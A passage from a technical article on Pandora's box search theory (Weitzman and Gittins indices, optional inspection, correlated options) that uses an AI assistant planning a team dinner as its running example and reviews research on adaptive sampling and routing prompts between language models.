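3. **Add up the plans.** The searcher takes only one, so no strategy can earn more than E[maxᵢ Kᵢ], the expected value of the highest capped value.

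4. **Show that Weitzman's rule earns this much.** Suppose a plan turns out to be worth more than its index. All remaining indices are no higher, so the search stops. Nothing found earlier can be better, because the search would then have stopped before reaching this plan. The searcher therefore takes it, and the two sides in step 2 are equal.

It remains to show that the plan i that the searcher takes has a capped value at least as high as that of any other plan j. If the searcher never checked j, its index sⱼ is no higher than either Vᵢ or sᵢ. If the searcher did check j, then Vⱼ ≤ Vᵢ, because i was the best find. If j came before i, Vⱼ is also no higher than sᵢ, or the search would have stopped before i. If j came after i, sⱼ is no higher than sᵢ. In every case, Kⱼ ≤ Kᵢ.

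For the dinner, the capped value of plan A is 8 or 0 with equal probability. That of plan B is 15 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and that of plan C is 6. The highest of the three is 15 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it is 8 or 6, depending on whether the user likes plan A. The expected value is

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6) = 8.6

This is the same as before, and the calculation doesn't use any costs. It also explains the loss from starting with plan A. One time in ten, the user likes both plans, so the assistant drops plan A even though it is worth 2 more than its index. The average loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the difference between 8.6 and 8.4.

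### The Gittins index

Weitzman's index is a special case of the *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins. Gittins was working on the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Each play brings both money and information about that machine.

Gittins's solution applies when a searcher has several independent processes and can advance only one at a time while the others stay unchanged. Each step may bring a reward or a cost, and it moves the process to a random new state. Suppose the searcher can only continue one process or stop and collect a sure payoff. The index of that process is the payoff at which stopping now and continuing for at least one more step are equally good. Scully and Terenin prove that a strategy is optimal if and only if it always advances a process with the highest index.

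A box is a short process of this kind that goes from closed to open to taken. Its Gittins index is Weitzman's index while it is closed and the value of the prize once it is open. One rule therefore covers both the order of search and when to stop. The searcher always acts on the box with the highest index, opening it if it is closed and taking it if it is open.

The more general theory also covers checks done in stages. An assistant could send a one-line description of a restaurant, then send the menu and price only if the user seems interested. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an index rule is still optimal as long as the searcher must complete every stage before taking an option. The assistant would update a plan's index after each stage and continue with the plan that has the highest index.

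### What the rule assumes

Each of the rule's main assumptions could fail for an assistant.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The values are independent | A user who rejects one expensive restaurant will probably reject the next |
| The searcher knows the distributions | The assistant has never planned anything for this user |
| A check reveals the full value | The user likes the description but not the food |
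| Earlier options stay available | Someone else books the table while the user looks at other plans |
| The searcher can't take an unchecked option | The user lets the assistant book without showing them the plan |

Some of these failures do little damage. If a check reveals only part of an option's value, the searcher can treat the option's expected value, given what the check revealed, as the prize. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* for a system that sends each prompt to one of several AI models. Opening a box means spending resources on a better estimate of how well a model would answer, for instance by reading the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of its reasoning. The system has to choose a model before the actual quality of the answer is known.

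Weitzman's rule is no longer optimal if earlier options may disappear. Beyhaghi and Cai report that when the searcher must take each option immediately or lose it, a simple threshold strategy still earns at least half of the best possible payoff. The problem changes more when the options' values depend on each other or when the searcher can take an option without checking it, and researchers have developed separate methods for these cases.

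Weitzman also assumed that the searcher opens one box at a time and can open as many as they like. If the organisation in his example could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 by itself if delays are ignored, compared with 28 for omega. Similarly, an assistant whose user will look at only one proposal should ignore the index and choose the plan with the largest expected gain from a single check. The rule also doesn't cover sending several plans in one message, which is often easier for the user than separate messages.

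Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that when the distributions are unknown, an index rule remains optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn about the options during the search. More recent work tests this kind of learning in language models.

### Sampling answers from a language model

*Best-of-N sampling* is a common way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model called a *reward model* scores them, and the system picks the highest-scoring one. Since N is the same for every prompt, the system generates all N answers even if the first one was excellent.

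Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box. The prize is the answer's score, and opening the box uses the computing power needed to produce the answer. The boxes for a given prompt are identical, so they share one index and their order doesn't matter. If the system knew the distribution of scores, it would keep producing answers until one scored above the index.

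An assistant that doesn't know the distribution of scores has to estimate the index from the scores it has seen. One method calculates an upper confidence bound, which is very probably higher than the true index, and stops when the best score so far exceeds that bound. The bound comes down towards the true index as more scores arrive, so early on the method tends to continue for too long rather than stop too soon.

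Kalayci and colleagues prove a limit on how much this loses compared with Weitzman's rule when the distribution is fully known. The limit is easiest to interpret when scores follow an exponential distribution, in which higher scores are steadily rarer. If the average score is μ and each answer costs c, the index is μ ln(μ/c). With an average of 1 and a cost of 0.01, the index is about 4.6, and one answer in a hundred scores higher. As long as the confidence bound holds, the expected loss is at most about μ, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The loss doesn't disappear as c falls, but it shrinks relative to the total payoff, which grows.

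The version they tested adds steps that the theorem's proof doesn't cover. Reward models give much higher scores on some prompts than on others, so this version compares each answer with an estimate of the model's top 1% of answers to the same prompt. To make the estimate, it transforms the scores so far and fits an exponential curve to the better half.

They tested it on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. In one experiment, they compared the two methods on score-based payoff minus the cost of sampling. The adaptive method did as well as or better than the best fixed N in nearly all cases, without anyone having to find that N first. In another, both methods used the same number of samples on average. The adaptive method found the better answer about half the time when the budget was small, which is no better than chance, and slightly more than 54% of the time when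 the budget was above 100 samples.

In their main result, the adaptive method needs 15–35% fewer samples than best-of-N to produce answers of the same quality. This is a demanding comparison because they chose the matching N separately for each prompt and model. But the experiment used a variant that stops at a quality level set by the user instead of calculating an index from the cost. The savings are therefore evidence for adaptive stopping, but only indirect evidence for Weitzman's index.

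Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, assume instead that scores follow a normal distribution with an unknown average and spread. Their system generates three answers, estimates both quantities, and looks up in a precomputed table whether another answer is worth its cost. It updates the estimates after every further answer, up to a maximum of 32. If the scores really are normally distributed, this is the best possible stopping rule given what the system has seen. On mathematics problems, using the same reward model throughout, they found:

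| | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Accuracy with BEACON | Average samples with BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

The system used between half and a sixth as many samples, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Fewer samples don't always mean a shorter wait, because best-of-N can generate all its answers at once, while an adaptive method must score each answer before it either stops or generates another.

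An assistant could hardly learn a user's tastes in this way. Even five proposals are a lot to show someone for one dinner, and because the plans would differ, the assistant would learn less about the next plan from each reaction than it could learn about the next score from one score. It would need to get its probabilities from somewhere else, such as the user's earlier choices. Following the best strategy may be easier than getting the probabilities. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested a simple variant of Pandora's problem that also allows choosing an option without checking it, and found that even a small reasoning model could follow the best strategy when given the probabilities.

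## Acting without asking: when checking is optional

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking it, but an assistant can often act on an option without checking it with the user. If a user says "just book something nice", the assistant can reserve plan A, the new restaurant, without asking first. This spares the user a question but risks a bad dinner. Doval (2017) analysed this variant of Weitzman's problem, known as *optional inspection*, in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*. Her example is a student who can accept a place at a school without attending its visit day.

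### One plan and a fallback

Suppose the assistant has one uncertain plan worth V, a fallback worth z, and a question that costs c and reveals V. It has three choices:

- carry out the plan unchecked, for an expected payoff of E[V];
- ask, then take the better of the two, for E[max(V, z)] − c;
- take the fallback, for z.

As in Weitzman's problem, asking is better than taking the fallback if z is below the plan's index. Asking is better than acting unchecked if E[max(V, z)] − E[V] is greater than c. Since max(V, z) − V equals max(z − V, 0), this means that

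E[max(z − V, 0)] > c

The left side is the average loss that the question prevents by revealing that the plan is worse than the fallback. It grows as the fallback improves. The *backup price* b is the fallback payoff at which it equals the question cost:

E[max(b − V, 0)] = c

The assistant should therefore act without asking if the fallback's value is below the backup price, ask if it is between the backup price and the index, and take the fallback if it is above the index.

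Plan A is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and showing it to the user subtracts 1 from the total payoff. Its backup price, b, is 2, because 0.5 × b = 1. Its index is still 8.

| Value of the fallback | Book plan A unchecked | Ask first | Take the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | **5** | **5** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **6.5** | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | **8** | **8** |
| 9 | 5 | 8.5 | **9** |

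The question is most useful when the fallback is worth 5, the same as plan A's average. With a fallback of 0, the assistant shouldn't ask, because a user who disliked the restaurant would have nothing better to switch to. This assumes a bad dinner is no worse than no dinner. If a bad dinner were worth −10, the backup price would be −8, and the assistant should ask even if the only alternative was to book nothing.

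### Plans that are never worth a question

As the cost of a question rises, the index falls and the backup price rises. For plan A, both equal 5 when the cost is 2.5. At a cost of 3, the index is 4 and the backup price is 6, so asking isn't the best choice for any fallback. Even with a fallback of 5, asking would bring 4.5, while taking the fallback or carrying out plan A without asking would bring 5.

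Doval proves that, with any number of plans, some optimal strategy never checks a plan whose backup price exceeds its index. The assistant can treat such a plan as a sure payoff equal to its average. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection*, derive the same limit while studying what a platform could charge buyers, or their AI agents, for reports on suppliers. No report is worth more than E[max(V − E[V], 0)], the average amount by which the option might exceed its mean. The buyer could always take the option unchecked, so only values above the mean can add anything. For plan A, this limit is 2.5.

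### Why no simple ordering works

Doval shows that Weitzman's rule is still optimal if the fallback is worth at least as much as every plan's backup price. The team dinner met this condition. The usual place was worth 6, while Plan B, the cooking class, has a backup price of 1.25, so the assistant would have gained nothing from permission to book without asking.

Now suppose the usual place may be closed, and the assistant has two new plans, a boat trip (D) and a supper club (E). Showing any plan costs 1.

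| | Plan A | Plan D | Plan E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible payoffs | 10 or 0 | 12 or 0 | 30, 6 or 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Average payoff | 5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Backup price | 2 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Index | 8 | 7 | 20 |

Take plans A and D first. If the usual place is open, the assistant should follow Weitzman's rule and show plan A first, which has an expected payoff of 7.1, compared with 7.0 for starting with D. If the usual place is closed, it should show plan D first and book plan A unchecked if the user dislikes the boat trip. This brings

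−1 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4

Showing plan A first would bring 5.2, and booking it immediately would bring 5. Plan A has the higher index, but it is also the better plan to book unchecked, and the assistant can no longer do that after showing it to the user. If the user turned it down, only the boat trip would be left.

When plan E, the supper club, is also available and the usual place is closed, the assistant should show E first. If the user thinks E is worth 6, it becomes the fallback, and the assistant should show plan A next. If the user thinks E is worth nothing, the assistant should show plan D next. No ranking fixed in advance can be optimal, because the best order for A and D depends on the user's answer about E. Doval made this point with the example of a student choosing among three schools.

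Earlier answers also affect whether to ask again. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two suppliers are each equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10, and a report on either costs 1. If the first is worth 10, the buyer takes it. If it is worth 0, the buyer takes the other one unchecked. A second report is worth buying only if the first supplier is worth 5. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (2026) has a similar case, in which a buyer who has found nothing of value takes a remaining option unchecked because it can't be worse.

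Doval gives two conditions that a plan must meet before an assistant may stop asking and carry it out without checking it, while other plans remain unchecked. The plan's average payoff must be at least as high as the index of every other unchecked plan, and its backup price must be at least as high as the fallback and the average payoff of every other unchecked plan. Plan A fails while plan D remains, since 5 is less than 7. A plan that meets both conditions may still be worth checking.

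Weitzman's order is still optimal in some cases, such as when all questions take the same effort and the plans have the same average value but differ in how spread out their values are. The most uncertain plan then has both the highest index and the lowest backup price, so it is the best plan to show and the worst to book unchecked. The assistant therefore follows Weitzman's order and considers booking a plan unchecked only when it is the last one left.

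### How hard the full problem is

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, and Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, independently found that at least one optimal strategy always has a fairly simple form. The searcher sets one box aside unopened and opens the others in a fixed order, with a threshold for each step. As soon as a find reaches its threshold, the searcher switches to Weitzman's rule for all the remaining boxes, including the one set aside. If no find reaches its threshold, the searcher takes the box set aside without opening it.

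In the dinner example, the assistant starts with the order E, then D, and keeps A back. The threshold after E is 1.75, because with a fallback worth that much, showing A and then D brings 5.4, the same as showing D and keeping A back. A supper club worth 6 is above the threshold, so the assistant switches to Weitzman's rule and shows A.

The hard part is finding the right order for the first phase. Fu and colleagues prove that this is *NP-hard*, meaning no method can solve every case in time that grows only moderately with the number of boxes, unless a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard is in fact easy. Their proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

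The proof turns each number into a box containing 0, ½ or 1 and adds two more boxes. One of these is expensive to open but has a high index. The searcher should take it without opening it if every other box contains 0, and open it next if a ½ turns up. The other extra box splits the numbers into those before it and those after it, and the best order makes the sums of the two groups as equal as possible. A fast method for ordering the boxes would therefore solve the partition problem too. The ½ is necessary because the problem is easy when every box contains either 0 or 1.

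This result limits an assistant less than it limits general methods, because five plans allow only 326 possible first phases, and a computer can evaluate them all. For longer lists, both papers give an *approximation scheme*, which gets within any chosen percentage of the best possible payoff. Its computing time grows moderately with the number of boxes, but very steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

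### Deciding in advance what to leave unchecked

More simply, the assistant can decide before its first question which plans it will never check, and check any other plan before taking it. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in an earlier paper also titled *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, call this a *committing policy*. The assistant treats an unchecked plan as a sure payoff equal to the plan's average payoff and applies Weitzman's rule to the rest. It never needs to commit to leaving more than one plan unchecked, because among those plans it would only take the one with the highest average. With n plans, there are only n + 1 policies to compare: one for each plan it could leave unchecked, and one that requires checking any plan before taking it.

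For the dinner with plans A, D and E and no usual place, these are the results:

| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Check every plan before booking it | 6.95 |
| Never check plan A | 7.10 |
| Never check plan D | 7.22 |
| Never check plan E | 6.62 |
| Best possible strategy | 7.37 |

The best committing policy here achieves 98% of the optimum. It sets aside plan D, which has the lowest average, so the assistant can show plan A at any point.

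A cruder strategy is to either follow Weitzman's rule or take the plan with the highest average value without checking it, whichever has the higher expected payoff. If no plan can have negative value, this earns at least half as much as the optimal strategy. The optimal strategy's payoff comes partly from plans it checks and partly from plans it takes unchecked. Weitzman's rule earns at least the first part and taking the plan with the highest average value earns at least the second, so the better of the two earns at least half the total.

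Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best committing policy always earns at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. For two boxes, they raised this guarantee to 80% and showed that it can't be higher. Beyhaghi and Cai later proved the 80% guarantee for any number of boxes. They note in their survey that Guha and others had already obtained the figure in 2008, in research on wireless networks that went largely unnoticed. That earlier proof covered only boxes with finitely many possible values.

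More recent work covers searchers who take several options at once, such as an assistant booking restaurants for three evenings. The number of committing policies then grows too quickly to compare them all. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (Scully and Doval, 2024) instead uses a coin toss for each option, weighted only by that option's own figures, to decide whether the searcher must check it or must not. If the searcher needs one option and wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of checking, the average total is at most a third above the lowest possible. *Combinatorial Selection with Costly Information* (2024) shows that when a searcher must pay to open a box but may first pay to peek inside, a simple commitment costs at most 1.618 times the optimum.

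Chawla, Christou and Dang (2025), in *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap*, return to maximising payoffs. Their fast method earns at least 63% of the optimum under many limits on which options can be chosen together, including a limit on how many. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg had shown that a policy this good exists, but the best fast method until then guaranteed only about 58%. Zhang and colleagues show that finding a seller's most profitable fees for reports is NP-hard even if each option has only two possible values. They also give a fast method that earns the seller at least a third of what full information is worth to the buyer.

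### A test on routing prompts between AI models

The prompt-routing system that Fisch and colleagues built at Google DeepMind is the most direct test of these rules. The router first estimates how well each model would do from that model's average score on the three most similar prompts on record, which takes little compute. It can then use more compute to get a better estimate from a small language model trained to predict scores. Inspection is optional because the router can also pick a model without getting the better estimate.

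The router assumes that, given the cheap estimates, the better estimate G follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected gain over a fallback v then has an exact formula:

E[max(G − v, 0)] = (μ − v) Φ((μ − v)/σ) + σ φ((μ − v)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. The index is the v at which this gain equals the cost of the estimate. Because the curve is symmetric, the backup price is as far below the mean as the index is above it. The earlier plan with an index of about 7.5 and a mean of 5 therefore has a backup price of about 2.5. The index and the backup price meet at the mean when the cost reaches about 0.4 standard deviations, so a check that costs more than that is never worth making.

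For each prompt, the router simulates every committing policy 100 times and follows the one with the best average result. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg's version values the model it sets aside at its mean, but the router uses that model's backup price because this worked slightly better in practice. The router also revises its other estimates after each purchase, since a hard prompt tends to be hard for every model. The 80% guarantee assumes independent values, so it doesn't cover this version.

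Fisch and colleagues tested the router in three settings:

- **Mathematics:** The router chose between a small model and a stronger one, whose use cost 0.66 when a correct answer was worth 1. The better estimate took into account the start of a model's reasoning.
- **Factual questions:** It chose between a model working from memory, one that could search Wikipedia and one that could search PubMed, a database of medical research. The better estimate took into account the passages that each search found.
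- **A large pool:** It chose among more than 100 open models. The better estimate used only the prompt, but analysed it more thoroughly.

The table shows the gap between the chosen model's score and that of the best model for the prompt, plus the amount spent on estimates, averaged over a range of costs. Lower figures are better.

| | Mathematics | Factual questions | Large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
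| Cheap estimates only | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Every costly estimate | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Same number of costly estimates, spent on close calls | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Pandora's router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The router bought an average of 0.58 of the 2 costly estimates available per prompt in mathematics, 1.4 of 3 for factual questions, and 3.7 of more than 100 in the large pool. Ignoring spending, its choices in the first two settings were almost as good as those made with every costly estimate, with gaps of 0.094 versus 0.090 in mathematics and 0.091 versus 0.084 for factual questions. In the large pool its choices were better, with a gap of 0.311 versus 0.370. A likely reason is that the highest of 100 noisy estimates often belongs to a model whose estimate is too high.

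The most informative comparison is with the method in the table's third row, which obtained resource-intensive estimates when the initial ones were close but used the router's total for how many to obtain. It did about as well in two of the three settings, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing how many estimates to obtain. Using the index to choose which ones to obtain made a clear difference only for factual questions.

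The averages also hide some cases where the router did worse than cheap estimates alone. When an estimate for a factual question cost 0.046, the router scored 0.157, while using only cheap estimates scored 0.150. At the highest cost in that setting, the router requested almost no estimates and still did slightly worse, so the problem must be how it adjusted the cheap ones. The normal distribution was only a rough fit, but modeling the uncertainty more accurately didn't improve the results.

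When estimates were expensive, most of the savings came from prompts for which the router bought no estimates. Weitzman's original rule can't achieve these savings because it requires at least one check.

In a second experiment, a single model decided whether to accept a prompt at a posted price, which served as the fallback. Under the three-way rule, the model accepted a low price, declined a high one, and paid for a better estimate of its own ability when the price was in between. Whatever the cost of checking, this did about as well as the better of always checking and never checking. But when the posted price came from cheap estimates of the other models, the model often increased its own profit while making the overall allocation worse in two of the three settings.

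### From routers to users

An assistant could use the same procedure with users. It would roughly estimate how much the user would like each plan, calculate the two prices, and ask only if the fallback fell between them. The main obstacle is a lack of data. The router had 9,504 training problems in mathematics alone, with a score for each model, whereas an assistant may have only a handful of past choices to learn one user's tastes from. Both prices depend on the average and the spread, and the assistant's estimates of these would be much rougher.

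The router's tenth estimate also uses the same resources as its first, and a bad choice is no worse for being unchecked. A user, though, may be angrier about a bad restaurant they never approved. Suppose this makes a bad dinner worth −2 instead of 0, but only if the assistant didn't ask. Booking plan A unchecked is then worth 4 instead of 5, and the assistant should do it only if the fallback is worth less than 0, instead of less than 2. An assistant designed without accounting for this would too often act without asking.

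Some actions need the user's consent whatever the expected payoff. A committing policy can easily accommodate this, because the designer can limit which plans the assistant may set aside to use without checking, and require it to check any other plan before using it. If no plan may be set aside, the assistant follows Weitzman's rule.

The three-way rule also assumes that a question is about one plan and that the answer doesn't change the value of the fallback. This assumption fails in the server example, because a user who says no to deleting the older backups has also said which set to delete, and that changes the value of the fallback.

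## When one answer bears on several options

The user's intent determines the value of every plan, so an answer about one plan also changes the estimates for the others, as it did for the two sets of backups. Weitzman's rule doesn't account for this.

### The same indices, a different order

Take the team dinner again, with a new restaurant (plan A), a cooking class (plan B) and the usual place (plan C). Showing the user plan A or plan B costs 1. Until now, a user who liked one plan was no more or less likely to like another. Suppose instead that the team wants one of three things:

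| What the team wants | Probability | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Something hands-on | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| A familiar evening | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Taken separately, each plan has the same odds as before, so the indices are still 8, 15 and 6. With independent values, the assistant did better by showing plan B first. Now it does better by showing plan A first:

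A first: −1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 6) = 9.3

B first: −1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−1 + 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 6) = 9.0

In the independent case, a user who liked plan A might still have loved plan B, so the assistant had to show plan B anyway. Here the user says yes to plan A half the time, which rules out plan B and ends the search. A no doubles the chance that plan B will succeed. Recomputing the indices after each answer doesn't help, because plan B has the highest index at the start.

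Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Staged Pandora's Box*. Two searches can have the same costs and fallback, and the same odds for each option taken separately, yet have different best first steps because the options' values are independent in one search and dependent in the other. So no rule that considers options only one at a time can be right in every case.

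### The belief as the state of the search

Some questions bear on several plans at once. "Would the team like to try something new?" separates the familiar evening from the other two intents but doesn't distinguish between those two. To compare asking this question with showing a plan, the assistant must track its whole belief about the intent instead of one number per plan.

If the answer to question q is y, Bayes' rule gives the revised belief:

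b_y(θ) = b(θ) p(y | θ, q) / p(y | q, b)

The best strategy then follows from the stopping equation for W(b), with a separate cost c(q) for each question. The value of a belief is the larger of the payoff from acting now and the payoff from asking the best question and continuing. Solving a problem backwards from its last decisions in this way is called *dynamic programming*.

For the dinner, acting now is worth 6. If every question costs 1 and the assistant may book a plan without showing it, the possible first questions compare as follows:

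| First question | Expected payoff if the assistant must act after the answer | Expected payoff if it may ask more |
|---|---|---|
| Show plan A | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Show plan B | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| "Something new?" | 5.8 | 9.1 |

The question about trying something new is worse than not asking when judged by itself, but it is a better way to start a conversation than showing plan B, because a yes leaves only two intents and one more question separates them. An open question that revealed the whole intent would be worth 10.8 minus a deduction for asking it. It would be the best choice if that deduction were less than 1.5, even though answering it might take the user longer than reacting to a plan.

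The right-hand column requires the assistant to consider every conversation that could follow, and the number of conversations grows quickly. With n yes-or-no questions and truthful answers, each question is either unasked, answered yes or answered no, so there are up to 3ⁿ states. Twenty questions give about 3.5 billion. If answers are unreliable, it may be worth repeating a question, and each repetition adds more possible beliefs to consider. An assistant that converses in ordinary language doesn't even have a fixed list of questions.

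### Where the one-step rule fails

Suppose the user asks the assistant to arrange a city tour for two guests. Each guest is equally likely to speak only English or only French, independently of the other. A joint tour is worth 10 if the guests share a language, and separate tours are worth 10 if they don't. The wrong choice is worth nothing in either case.

Acting now is worth 5. If the assistant asks about the first guest and learns that she speaks French, the chance that the languages match is still one half, so the best action is still worth 5. The same is true of asking about the second guest. Neither question adds anything by itself, and each subtracts 1 from the payoff, so under the one-step rule the assistant acts immediately. Asking both questions reveals whether the languages match and yields 10 − 2 = 8.

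An assistant that looked two questions ahead would get this right, but it would fail on a longer version of the problem. Suppose the right action depends on whether the number of yeses to four such questions is odd or even. After three answers, both actions are still equally likely to be right, and the fourth answer determines which one is. Asking all four questions yields 10 − 4 = 6, but an assistant that looked only three questions ahead would act at once and get 5 on average.

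The one-step rule can lead the assistant to stop asking questions too early, but never too late. Under the rule, the assistant asks a question only if asking it and then acting on the answer is better than acting now, even after counting the burden of asking. In that case, acting now can't be optimal.

It stops at the right time if, whenever no single question is worth asking on its own, that stays true after any answer the user might give. Suppose the assistant plans to keep asking from such a point. The last question in the plan isn't worth asking, so the assistant can drop it without loss. The question before it is now the last, so the assistant can drop that too, and so on until none remain. The tour example doesn't meet this condition because the first answer raises the value of the second question from 0 to 5.

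The condition holds when answers never make the remaining questions more valuable. This is why the rule stops at the right time in Weitzman's problem, where opening a box can only improve the fallback.

Researchers have proved much less about dependent values. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies the search for good settings of a system that is expensive to test, such as a machine-learning model. A result at one setting also changes the forecast for similar settings. The paper's method stops when no single test's expected improvement exceeds its cost. If results were independent, this would be Weitzman's stopping rule. For dependent results, the paper proves that the method does at least as well on average as stopping after the first test, which is a weak guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the method usually matched or beat the other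 stopping rules tested.

### Guarantees for correlated boxes

Computer scientists have looked for fast methods that come close to the best strategy when the boxes' values are correlated. Most study a searcher who minimises the total of the price paid and the cost of checking. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of comparing prices on competing websites and finding the fastest route through traffic. A guarantee of factor 4 means the expected total is at most four times that of some benchmark strategy.

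The choice of benchmark matters a great deal because a fully adaptive strategy can need far fewer checks than a fixed-order one. A *fully adaptive* strategy chooses each option to check based on what it has found so far. A *fixed-order* strategy sets the order in advance and adapts only the decision to stop. The survey talk *Optimization with Costly Information* (Chawla, 2026) illustrates the gap with an example in which one of many options is free and the rest have an infinite price. A separate box isn't worth taking, but its contents identify the free option. An adaptive searcher opens that box and then the free option, which takes two checks. With 100 candidates, the best fixed order takes 50.5 checks on average.

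A clarifying question about an attribute resembles that first box. The comparison is only an illustration, but it suggests that the best fixed order is a poor standard for an assistant, because an assistant asks about an attribute largely so that the answer can change what it does next.

These are the main results:

| Source | Total cost, at most | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues (2019) | 9.22 times the benchmark | Best fixed order |
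| Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* | 4.428 or 5.828 times, depending on the version | Best fixed order |
| Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* | 4 times | Best fixed order |
| Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* | A factor that grows roughly with log m, for m scenarios | Best fully adaptive strategy |

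Gergatsouli and Tzamos stay closest to Weitzman. When the aim is a low price, the index of a box with price v is the σ that solves E[max(σ − v, 0)] = c. The searcher opens the box with the lowest index and stops if the price inside is no higher than that index. Otherwise, the searcher revises the probabilities, recomputes the indices and continues. When prices are independent, this is Weitzman's rule.

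One version of the method uses the exact price it has seen to revise the probabilities, and has a factor of 5.828. The other uses only the fact that the price was too high to stop, and has a better factor of 4.428. Both figures are upper limits on the loss, so the lower one doesn't show that ignoring information is better in practice. But the second version can learn the probabilities from a moderate number of past examples. The first in general can't, because an exact price could encode the location of the best box, as in the talk's example, and a searcher can't work out an arbitrary code from a limited sample.

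The factor of 4 is the best any fast method can achieve against a fixed order, unless P = NP. This follows from an earlier proof of the same limit for the special case in which every option is either free or unacceptable. Bansal and colleagues first solve a simplified version of the problem in which the searcher can divide its time between boxes. They use the solution to set the rates at which boxes come up in a random order, and the searcher stops when the time on this schedule reaches half the lowest price found.

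For fully adaptive strategies, Chawla and colleagues (2021) link the problem to the *uniform decision tree* problem, in which a searcher must find out which of m equally probable hypotheses is true, using as few tests as possible on average. The animal game is an example, with yes-or-no questions as the tests. Pandora's searcher has a slightly different task, because it can stop at a low price without knowing which scenario it is in. Chawla and colleagues prove that a good approximation for either problem gives a nearly as good one for the other. When Chawla gave the survey talk in June 2026, it was still unknown whether a fast method can achieve a constant factor.

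They also consider a case closer to an assistant whose users fall into a few types. Given the type, the options' values are independent, so a searcher who knows the type can follow Weitzman's rule. The difficulty is learning the type without too much searching. Their method comes within a constant factor of the optimum if, for each option, any two types have either identical or clearly different odds, but its running time grows very steeply with the number of types.

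These guarantees are all about minimising cost, so an assistant that maximises payoff minus question costs can't rely on them. For that objective, Chawla and colleagues (2019) show that no fast method can guarantee any constant fraction of the best payoff, even when the benchmark is limited to strategies that check a set of options chosen in advance. The objective is a difference between two amounts, so a small error in either can wipe it out. If the best strategy finds a prize worth 100 and spends 99, a strategy that finds the same prize but spends 2% more makes a loss.

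Restating the assistant's problem as minimizing a loss wouldn't help much, because an assistant that never asked could still pass a factor-4 test. Suppose a designer measures the loss as the shortfall from the ideal dinner plus the penalty for asking questions. An assistant that knew the user's intent without asking would earn 10.8 on average. Compared with that, showing plan A first loses 1.5 and booking the usual place without asking loses 4.8, which is only 3.2 times as much.

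Some kinds of dependence still allow an index rule. *Nested search* (2026) proves this for a search with a tree structure and derives the searcher's expected payoff. An assistant's search might have this form if the assistant chose a neighbourhood first and then a restaurant there, and if what it learned about one neighbourhood had no bearing on the others.

### Partial checks

A question may also reveal only part of a single plan's value. Kleinberg and colleagues' index rule covers checks done in stages if the searcher must complete every stage in order. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let the searcher skip the cheap stage and go straight to the full check. In their model, the options are independent and the searcher aims to maximise payoff minus costs.

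A cheap check can make a search worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. In one example, each box contains 110 or nothing with equal probability, and a full check costs 100. With only full checks available, no box is worth opening, because the average prize is 55. Now suppose a quick check costs 1 and shows whether a box is full. The searcher needs two quick checks on average to find a full box and one full check to collect the prize, for an average gain of 110 − 100 − 2 = 8.

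Their second example shows why a fixed index can't determine which of the two checks to use. A job candidate has a 0.01 probability of being exceptional, with a value of 2. Otherwise, the candidate's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An on-site interview costs 1/3 and reveals the exact value, while an online interview costs 1/300 and reveals only whether the candidate is exceptional. An employer with no other candidate should go straight to the on-site interview, because even an ordinary candidate is worth seeing. An employer who already has a candidate worth 1 should interview online first and invite only an exceptional candidate on site.

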